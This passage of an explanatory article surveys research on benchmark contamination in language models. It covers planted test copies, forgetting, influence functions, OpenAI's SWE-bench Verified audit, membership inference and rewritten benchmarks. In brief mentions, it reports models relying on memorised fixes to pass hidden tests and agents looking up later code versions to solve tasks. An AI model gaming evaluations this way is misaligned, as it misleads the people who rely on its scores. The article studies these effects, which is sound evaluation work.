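| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies were enough to raise the largest model's score by more than 15 points. With 144 copies, even the smallest model got nearly every question right, compared with well under half of the questions it had not seen.

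More training data weakened the effect. When the team trained the 124-million-parameter model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies spread through the data no longer made a measurable difference. In another run, the team inserted all the copies early in training. After a further five times the Chinchilla amount of fresh text, even the questions that had appeared 144 times gave no advantage. The fresh text mattered, because some of the advantage remained when the team repeated the same 100 million tokens instead.

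The team also found forgetting in a larger model, a partly trained Olmo with 7 billion parameters. Adding four copies of each of four benchmarks to its training data raised its average score by 17 points. The next 13% of the remaining training erased 87% of that gain.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common practice in which developers shrink all the weights slightly at every step of training. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − γλ. After T steps, an old update keeps this fraction of its original size:

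(1 − γλ)ᵀ

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the fraction after 100,000 steps is about 5%. The models in the experiments forgot even faster than the formula implies. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that Llama 3 405B, one of Meta's largest models, had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. This is only a rough guide, because early text also affects what a model learns from later text.

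Forgetting is less complete when the copies are spread throughout training. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested this with their 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on seven times the Chinchilla amount of data. Four copies added about one point, and 144 copies added 19. Spread-out copies are probably more realistic for a popular competition problem, which may appear on hundreds of web pages.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained larger models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and paired each with a model trained without the inserted material. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of the test questions raised accuracy on three benchmarks. The effect of repeated copies grew more slowly in the models trained on 500 billion. Timing mattered here too, as the finished model did not retain material inserted only in the first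 quarter of training, while material from the last quarter left the strongest traces. The GPQA questions in Soofi S came in a late phase, so the model had relatively little time to forget them.

The models in *Hubble* often learned very narrowly. Training on some of a benchmark's questions didn't help with the rest, apart from small improvements on two benchmarks. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun or blank refers to, the models did worse on memorised questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen. Models that trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, failed to answer the originals. This conflicts with Spiesberger and colleagues' findings for MuSR. One likely reason is that they fine-tuned a finished model on fully worked solutions, while the *Hubble* models trained on short questions and answers scattered through ordinary web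 text.

Multiple-choice questions are also relatively easy to memorise, because the model only has to pick the right option. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test. One copy made the models measurably better at predicting the text of the solutions, but scores stayed near the baseline with up to ten copies and jumped at around 100, which would be roughly 2% of the largest model's training data.

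When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero. This clearly shows that the models had memorised solutions without learning how to solve the problems, but models this small could hardly do competition mathematics in any case. A more capable model might learn a method from the same solutions.

Models also reproduced memorised solutions less reliably when their output was more random. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a program chooses each token from the model's predictions, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved scores for models with little contamination but cut them by a factor of up to 40 for the most contaminated ones. The drop was larger for longer solutions, since one wrong token can lead the model away from the text it memorised.

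These experiments mostly tested models before fine-tuning, which almost every commercial model goes through. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tested the effect of fine-tuning in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. They trained four models of up to 4 billion parameters on five copies each of MBPP and GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, then on more than 23 billion tokens of clean text. After this, the contaminated models scored about the same as their uncontaminated counterparts. The researchers then fine-tuned both on legitimate practice questions, and the gap reopened, to more than 2 points in nearly every case and about 4 in the largest.

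So the earlier training had not erased the answers, even though it appeared to have done so from the scores. Contamination helped only on the contaminated tests when the models were fine-tuned on worked examples, but it also helped somewhat on similar, uncontaminated tests when they were fine-tuned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct answer. The differences are small, and the margins of error don't cover the variation between training runs, but they are still a reason not to treat a vanished gap as proof that a model has lost the answers.

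These findings are hard to extend to the largest commercial models. Those models have far more parameters, so they memorise text from fewer copies, but they also train on far more text, which weakens the effect of each copy. Seeing a test on a single page early in training probably adds little to a model's score, but seeing it on many sites, or in a batch of practice questions late in training, could add a good deal.

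### Which documents shaped the answer

Inserting a test question into the training data shows how one document affects a score. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead started from a model's answers and asked which of 5 million training documents had most affected each one. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using 80 questions for each. Half the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The others needed simple mathematics, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line.

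Nobody can afford to retrain a model millions of times, leaving out one document each time, so the team estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here f is the log-probability that the model gives to its answer, and L is its penalty on the document. The gradient ∇L shows how the penalty changes as each weight changes, and so how training on the document would move the weights. The gradient ∇f shows how the answer's log-probability changes with each weight. H describes how sharply the total penalty over all the training data curves as the weights move. Multiplying ∇L by the inverse, H⁻¹, helps estimate where the weights would settle. The influence is positive if giving the document slightly more emphasis in training would make the answer more probable.

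The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the 5 million documents. The top documents for these questions tended to show how to do that kind of problem, for example with a formula or a piece of code for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the answers to others with different numbers. Individual documents also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones.

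This is some of the most direct evidence that language models can apply a learned method without retrieving a stored answer. But the questions were easy, and the team chose types of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time. Results might differ for harder problems with famous solutions.

The estimate also has technical limits. The 5 million documents held about 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training data, so they may not have included the most influential document for a question. H is too large to calculate for a model with billions of weights. The team approximated it by treating the model's layers as independent and leaving out some of the weights, and they ignored the effect of fine-tuning on H. The method also scores each document separately. If a fact appears on a thousand pages, each page may have little influence even though the model depends on them together.

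Ruis and colleagues tested their influence scores by removing the highest-scoring documents from a fine-tuning dataset and training the model again. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This supports the ranking in fine-tuning, where retraining is practical, but it is less direct evidence about the much larger first stage of training.

A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of their model's training data with artificial arithmetic word problems. The model then solved some problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on, including one that took 11 steps. The improvement on these longer problems was small, but the researchers had generated the practice problems themselves, so they knew that none was long enough for the model to copy a complete solution from it.

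### Leaving material out

Researchers can also leave a whole subject out of a model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered out documents about hazardous topics in biology and compared the resulting models with ones trained on unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on tests of those topics but about as well on general tests. They could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt.

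This distinguishes a model's knowledge of a subject from its ability to work with information about it. The filtered model would do badly on a closed-book test of the subject, but could do well on an open-book test without further training. A correct answer on the open-book test is better evidence of reasoning if the supplied text leaves something to work out.

A more ambitious version would withhold everything written after a certain date from the training data and test whether the model can make later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

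The model could draw on much of the work that preceded general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, mathematicians had developed most of the geometry he would need, and astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. In 1911 Einstein predicted that gravity bends starlight, though by only about half the amount that general relativity gives. Deriving the rest of the theory would still go well beyond recall or adaptation, because the training data would not contain the final equations.

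That conclusion would depend on keeping later knowledge out, which is difficult. A scanned book from 1905 may have a modern introduction, and a library may have recorded the wrong date for a later edition. Fine-tuning could also introduce later knowledge, because the people or models that write the examples already have it. Researchers could look for leaks by asking about later events, such as the sinking of the *Titanic* in 1912. They would also have to word their questions carefully, since asking whether gravity might be the curvature of space and time gives away the central idea.

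Success under those conditions would be strong evidence that a model can make a major discovery from earlier knowledge, but failure would be much harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, and it contains no computer code and none of the worked solutions that today's models learn from. A model trained on it might fail because it was generally weak, which would show little about what a system with modern training could derive.

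## Probing proprietary models for memorised test material

Outsiders can study a proprietary model only by sending it text and examining the words it writes and, with some services, the probabilities it assigns to those words. A model that has memorised a test may reproduce parts of it or give its exact wording an unusually high probability.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 and that AI developers widely used to report progress. The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that a contributor later fixed. The model receives the report, called an issue, and the project's code from before the fix. It has to change the code to fix the problem,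 and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks from a larger benchmark, SWE-bench, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

The issues, fixes and tests in SWE-bench Verified are public, and developers often train models on code from GitHub. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tested its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorised tasks. GPT-5 questioned each model. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, the issue, the human-written fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details it had not supplied. It could reword its questions, change the tested model's standing instructions, or write the first words of the tested model's reply. After each turn, a judge model graded the evidence of contamination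 on a scale from "none" to "strong".

GPT-5 had the answers, so it could have revealed them to the models it was probing. OpenAI had a second judge check the strong cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

The clearest example is from Gemini, which was given a prompt containing the ID "django__django-11099" and asked for the exact issue and fix. Its output described the issue as Django accepting usernames that end in a line break, and the fix as replacing `$` with `\Z` in two search patterns. It also gave the right file and line numbers. The ID contains only the project's name and a number, so Gemini could not have worked any of this out from the prompt.

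The examples from the other two models are weaker evidence of memorisation. GPT-5.2 received the hint that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote the same condition as the real fix, which stops the login if either the username or the password is missing. But a programmer who knew Django could work out most of this from the hint. OpenAI called GPT-5.2's version the exact fix, but it puts the condition too early, before Django checks whether the username has arrived under another label, so it would reject some valid logins.

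Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy package, and the comment above them. The real fix just deleted those lines, so Opus could have memorised them from an older copy of Astropy without seeing the fix. The prompt had also described what the change did.

### The 31 nearly impossible tasks

A model that recites a fix when questioned has been exposed to it, but may not use it when doing the task. OpenAI had separate evidence on whether models do this from GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new setting, `edit_only`, that was not requested in the issue. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had a setting of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" (it was added in 4.1), and expected hidden tests to check the new behaviour.

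This is good evidence of use, because the remembered fact appears in the model's reasoning on the task. It is also fairly good evidence of dependence, since a programmer who had never heard of `edit_only` would be unlikely to choose that name, and the tests would reject any other. OpenAI published the reasoning for only this one of the 31 tasks. If GPT-5.2 depended on memory for all of them, that would account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. Memory may have helped with ordinary tasks too, but measuring that would require a similar model without the exposure.

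The tasks were nearly impossible because of faults in the benchmark, which OpenAI investigated separately. Its engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned.
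- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue had not asked for. In one case, a contributor had fixed three problems at once, and the model saw the description of only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. The rate among the remaining 362 is probably lower, because OpenAI had picked out the tasks that o3 found hard.

Flawed tests are a different problem from contamination, and on their own they make a capable model look worse. But they also give an advantage to a model that has memorised the fix, because it can reproduce the name the tests require.

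OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, and stopped reporting scores. The flaws and the recited fixes are reason enough to retire the benchmark, but they are weaker evidence for OpenAI's conclusion about the gains. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A model that solved everything except the 82 flawed tasks would score 83.6%, so better programming ability could in principle explain the whole rise.

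Agents may also have looked up some fixes. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found cases of this, in which agents accessed later versions of the code.

### Remembering the fix or knowing the project

Someone who has worked on Django for years can often guess from a bug's description alone which file contains it. A model trained on Django's code may be able to do the same without having memorised any of the fixes. This possibility is the main difficulty in interpreting an earlier study of the benchmark.

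In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the code or a list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched a file that the real fix had changed.

| Source of the issues | Tasks | Correct file named |
|---|---|---|
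| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57–71% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 50–68% |
| Seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch | 245 | below 53% |

Some issues mention the file, including 27% of those in Verified. When Liang and colleagues left these out, the pattern remained.

They attributed the decline within the 12 projects to models having memorised particular tasks, and the lower accuracy outside them to "repository-bias" memorisation, meaning over-familiarity with those projects. But models still named the right file for at least half of the newer issues, which suggests that much of their success came from knowing the projects. The difference between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench could also have a cause other than memorisation, since engineers had selected Verified's tasks for clear descriptions.

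The models may also have memorised fixes for some of the newer issues, so these are not a clean comparison either. Most of them appeared after SWE-bench collected its tasks, but not necessarily after the models' training cutoffs.

Liang and colleagues also ran two tests for memorised code. In the first, they deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. Up to 34.9% of the five-token runs that a model wrote for Verified matched the real code, compared with up to 18.2% for newer issues. The newer issues come from the same projects, so familiarity with a project explains this gap less easily. In the second test, models saw only the lines before a fix and had to continue the code. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks, with Claude 4 Opus the highest. Some changed passages are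 short, so a model could have predicted a few of them without having seen them before.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, probed four newer models by revealing each issue a piece at a time. Human experts judged whether the model had produced details that were not yet in the prompt. For every model, they found signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks, and recall of the fix or its tests in more than 18%. The larger figure includes tasks where the model only named an affected file or function, which it could do from general familiarity with the codebase.

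The team then tested how much familiarity contributed to scores. They gave agents disguised copies of the projects, with the files and functions renamed, the code reordered and passages near the fix rewritten. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The code still worked the same way. Three models lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points on Verified. A fourth lost 14.4, but the team had tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming lowered scores the most, while rewording the issue had little effect.

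Misleading names could also confuse an agent that had never seen the project. To check this, the team repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the familiarity explanation, but a loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance variation could hide.

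So agents depend on familiarity to some extent, although all four models kept roughly three quarters or more of their original scores. In one Django task, the agent submitted the same fix in both versions but needed 217 steps when the code was disguised and 37 when it wasn't. Even the scores on disguised code may partly reflect memory, because a model can recognise a problem from its description and recall how someone solved it.

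### Estimating exposure from probabilities

Training a model on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it. Membership inference methods use a model's probabilities to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data.

One of the best known is Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It relies on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very surprising. The method takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

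Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to token xᵢ given the tokens before it, and the sum covers only the E least probable tokens. The inventors found that k = 20 worked best. If the result is above a chosen threshold, the method classifies the text as training data.

If each of the ten words in "The museum bought the vase from a dentist in Ghent" is a token, then with k = 20 only the two least probable words count. These are likely to be "dentist" and "Ghent". A model that has never seen the sentence might give them probabilities of 0.002 and 0.01. The natural logarithms of these are −6.21 and −4.61, so the score, their average, is −5.41. A model that trained on the sentence might give them 0.05 and 0.10, for a score of −2.65. A threshold of −4 would separate the two models. If every other word had a probability of 0.5 in both models,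 averaging over all ten words would give −1.64 and −1.08, a much smaller gap.

Evaluators usually have only one model and do not know what score it would have given a text without having seen it. A plain sentence such as "She sat down at the table and drank her tea" may score highly because every word is easy to predict. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% Prob tends to classify unseen text made of common words as training data.

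Researchers measure such methods by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 on WikiMIA, a test its inventors built from 394 Wikipedia event pages created before 2017 and 394 created after the start of 2023. The models they tested could not have trained on the later pages.

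### When the method detects the date

Pages from 2023 also mention people, products and events that the older pages do not, so a model may assign them lower probability simply because they are recent.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) removed this difference by using the Pile, a public dataset whose creators had held back a portion for testing. They tried five methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters that had trained on the rest. AUC stayed below 0.6 for every type of text except computer code. For Wikipedia text and the largest model, Min-K% Prob scored 0.517, barely better than chance. When the team replaced the unseen pages with ones from August 2023 or later, the same method scored 0.719 on the same model.

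They suggested two reasons for the poor results. Large models usually train on each text about once, among billions or trillions of other tokens, so a single text leaves little trace. Unseen texts also overlap with the training data. On average, about a third of the seven-word runs in the unseen Wikipedia pages appeared there. Changing a single token in a training text was also enough to make the methods class it as unseen, so a lightly edited test question might escape detection.

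Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how well clues to a text's date can separate texts a model has seen from those it hasn't. They wrote programs that sorted the texts without consulting any model. On WikiMIA, a program that only counted words identified 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The best published method that used a model identified 43.2% at the same error rate. The blind programs did better than such methods on all eight datasets they tried. Even one month made a difference, since papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times more likely than February's to contain the term "GPT-4" or a tag from a conference with a deadline that month.

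Someone checking a benchmark can easily make the same mistake. If a model predicts the text of questions from the 2024 AIME better than that of questions from 2026, its training data may include the 2024 exam, or the two exams may differ in style or topic.

Better-controlled experiments since then have found a real but weak signal. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many comparison models to measure how probable a text is under models that were trained on it and models that were not. This worked on models of up to 1 billion parameters, but AUC remained below 0.7 in practical settings. Outsiders could not afford to do the same for a leading commercial model, even if they knew how its developer had trained it.

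Some researchers still test new methods on groups of texts from different dates. *Gap-K%* (2026) used WikiMIA along with a better-matched test. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a fairer comparison for open models, which takes a copy of the model saved partway through training and compares text already used in training with text that was due to be used next. Both sets of text come from the same source, so their dates should match.

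In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 18 detection methods on the open OLMo 2 models. They matched seen and unseen texts for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality, until a program that only counted words did no better than chance at telling them apart. The best methods reached an average AUC of 0.68, and Min-K% Prob reached 0.66. Curated mathematics, including questions from GSM8K, was much easier to detect than other material, which is encouraging for anyone checking mathematics benchmarks. But when they deliberately mismatched the groups, AUC changed by as much as 0.42, and none of the methods that work without labelled examples were robust to the mismatch.

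In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference works on language models only when researchers test many documents together. A difference too small to classify one question can become clear when averaged over 500. But averaging doesn't remove differences in date or style, which also become clearer with more questions.

### Using chance to rule out false alarms

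A convincing test needs a known false positive rate, the probability of flagging a model that was not trained on the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership inference cannot provide one for a commercial model. Estimating the rate would require retraining the model without the text. Comparing the text with newer ones brings back the problem of dates, since any difference in the results may come from when the texts were written.

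Their solution is to add something random to the text before publishing it. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to an article and later compare the probability a model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to the alternatives. There are a billion possible numbers, so if the model was never exposed to the article, the chance that the real one ranks among its 1,000 most probable is at most one in a million. This holds for any model because the site chose the number at random.

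Most existing benchmarks contain no such number, but the order of their questions can sometimes serve the same purpose. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) used this in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. Authors usually publish a benchmark as a file with the questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should not assign it a higher probability than any other order. But a model that was trained on the file may have learned to predict the start of question 2 from the end of question 1.

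To run the test, an evaluator joins the questions in their published order and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to all the tokens. The evaluator then shuffles the questions m times and calculates the total for each shuffled version. If b of the shuffled versions score higher than the published one, the p-value is:

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose the published order scores −48,210 and the evaluator tries 99 shuffles, of which two score higher. Then p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, where the added 1 counts the published order itself. Without exposure, the published order is equally likely to take any place among the 100 versions, so it would rank in the top three 3% of the time. Even if it beat all 99 shuffles, p would be 0.01, and reaching one in a million would take about a million shuffles.

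Oren and colleagues therefore developed a version that needs less computation. They cut the file into blocks and shuffle the questions within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. If the model never saw the file, these differences should average zero. Suppose the differences for 50 blocks average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2/√50, or about 0.28, so the average is 2.8 standard errors above zero. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.003.

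They tried this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, after planting test files in its training data. The method did not detect files that appeared once, began to work reliably at around four copies, and gave p-values close to zero at ten or more. They then tested several public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little sign of contamination. The main exception was Mistral on a set of school science questions, where p was 0.001. Because they had run dozens of tests, they treated this result as borderline.

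The guarantee fails if the order is not arbitrary. If questions are numbered or grouped by topic, even a model that has never seen them will assign a higher probability to their published order than to a shuffled one. As a check, the team ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical text, and on GPT-2, which is older than one of the benchmarks. The test flagged at least one of these models on 14 of that benchmark's files, though neither could have trained on them, so the team excluded those files.

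The ordering test does not require access to the weights or the training data, but the evaluator needs the model's probabilities for long passages of supplied text. Min-K% Prob also needs such probabilities, which many commercial services do not return. The ordering test also detects only copies of the benchmark file. A model that learned SWE-bench fixes from Django's own history, or AIME answers from separate forum pages, would not assign a higher probability to the benchmark's order than to a shuffled one.

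### Why a negative result proves little

A positive result is convincing when it would be very unlikely if the model had not seen the test material. A low p-value from a properly shuffled file meets this standard, as does Gemini's reply to a bare ID number. A recited passage is weaker evidence if the model could have predicted it or pieced it together from similar pages.

A negative result has many possible explanations. The model may never have seen the material, or it may have seen a translation, learned the method without the wording, or memorised the answer in a form that the prompts did not elicit. Fine-tuning may have taught it not to recite. The memory may also be too weak to detect but still affect scores later. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that fine-tuning brought back a gap in scores that had almost disappeared.

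Suppose a probe flags 30% of exposed models and 1% of unexposed ones, and an evaluator puts the probability of exposure at 50% before the test. A positive result raises that probability to about 97%, while a negative result lowers it only to about 41%.

A negative result is more informative when the probe is more sensitive. The ordering test worked well on files planted ten times, so Oren and colleagues could reasonably say that the public models had probably not trained on many exact copies of most of the benchmarks. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, partly because the same questioning had produced fewer and milder signs of memorisation and no complete fix. This makes heavy exposure to SWE-bench Pro less likely, but the models may still have trained on fixes that they did not recite.

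## Comparing scores on old, altered, new and secret questions

Evaluators can also test for memorisation without looking for the memorised text, by giving the model questions it cannot have seen and comparing its score with the one it got on the published test. If the new questions are equally hard, a model that relied on remembered answers should do worse on them.

Suppose a model answers 410 of 500 published questions correctly (82%) and 375 of 500 new ones (75%). Luck could explain some of the 7-point gap, since another 500 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. For scores p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ questions, the standard error of the gap is:

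√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The standard error of the gap here is about 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from 1.9 to 12.1 points, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 questions in each set, the interval would run from −4.3 to 18.3 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence of a real difference. The interval accounts only for luck. If the new questions are harder, a model that memorised nothing will still score lower on them.

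The gap between a model's scores on old and new questions measures how much it relied on memorised answers, rather than how many it had memorised. Suppose a model memorised every answer in the published test but could have solved 97% of the questions anyway. It would score 100% on the old questions and 97% on equally hard new ones, a difference that most comparisons are too small to detect.

### Rewriting school arithmetic

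GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, has been public since 2021, so by 2024 almost any model might have trained on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, therefore commissioned a similar test, GSM1k. Writers working without AI studied three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After further checks, the team removed some problems so that the answers were similar in size to GSM8K's, leaving 1,205 of the original 2,108.

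The team then checked whether people found the two tests alike. Given four old problems and one new one, workers picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones in the same amount of time, so the new test may be slightly easier.

The worst models still scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. For tests of these sizes and accuracy around 80%, the margin of error on the gap is about 3 points, so luck does not explain a drop that large. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Models that gave the GSM8K text a higher probability also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorisation is part of the cause.

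The models did not rely on memorisation alone. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of a gap between old and new problems. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone, and suggested that the model was good enough at arithmetic not to need the memorised answers.

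The comparison matches difficulty by counting steps, which the team acknowledged is a rough method. A gap in scores could also come from heavy training on GSM8K-style problems, without any exposure to the test itself. The team also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, after which newer models could train on it too.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered existing problems instead of commissioning new ones. In one GSM8K problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. A template would replace the name and numbers with blanks, which could be filled with Maria, four pages and three friends. The same method would then give 1,248. The team made templates from 100 problems, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models.

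For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B barely fell, while those for several smaller models fell more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. More generally, they suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

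The scores don't fully support the second claim. The team treated the variation between versions as a sign of fragility because the best and worst of the 50 sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But each set had only 100 problems, so random mistakes at a steady rate would produce a similar spread. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18.

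The results from the 21 models are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all the models took the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to have slightly easier numbers, every model's results would shift in the same direction. The team kept the new numbers close to the original range to limit this effect.

In another experiment, the team added irrelevant details. One problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65% on such problems. The drop shows a real weakness in the models, but it is poor evidence of memorisation because the extra detail makes the problem harder. Schoolchildren, for instance, often assume that every number in a problem is relevant.

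### Familiar problems with unfamiliar rules

A counterfactual task keeps the procedure but changes a rule that people usually take for granted. In base 9, for example, each place is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 27 and 35, a solver adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over. The solver writes 3, carries 1, and gets 63. A model that uses ordinary base-10 arithmetic will answer 62.

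Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on tasks like this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). The models did much worse under the unfamiliar rules, though often well above chance. They did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

The last finding shows that recall is an incomplete explanation. Base 8 is no easier than base 9 in principle, but training data probably contains far more of it. A person who understands carrying will also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, because years of practice push them towards the base-10 answer. The drop shows that a model's skill depends on practice with particular rules, but not that the model was reciting memorised answers in base 10. Partial success in base 9 is some evidence that the skill transfers.

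School arithmetic has since become too easy to reveal much, because leading models had passed 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024. Later tests use harder material. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. Some of that loss must be because the new problems are harder, but some models also applied the old method where it no longer worked. The disguised copies of SWE-bench projects test programming in a similar way, and in both cases the models kept most of their scores.

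### Questions newer than the model

Altered questions still resemble ones the model may know. Evaluators can avoid this by using questions written after its training cutoff.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, used such questions to investigate a puzzle about Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement training improved Qwen2.5's mathematics even when the rewards were random or were given for wrong answers. But the same training seldom helped models such as Llama.

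Wu and colleagues showed a Qwen2.5 mathematics model the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, and had it write the rest. The model reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and it often gave the right answer despite being shown only part of the question. A Llama model completed 3.8%, so the endings were not easy to guess. The Qwen model completed none of the problems from a test published in May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release.

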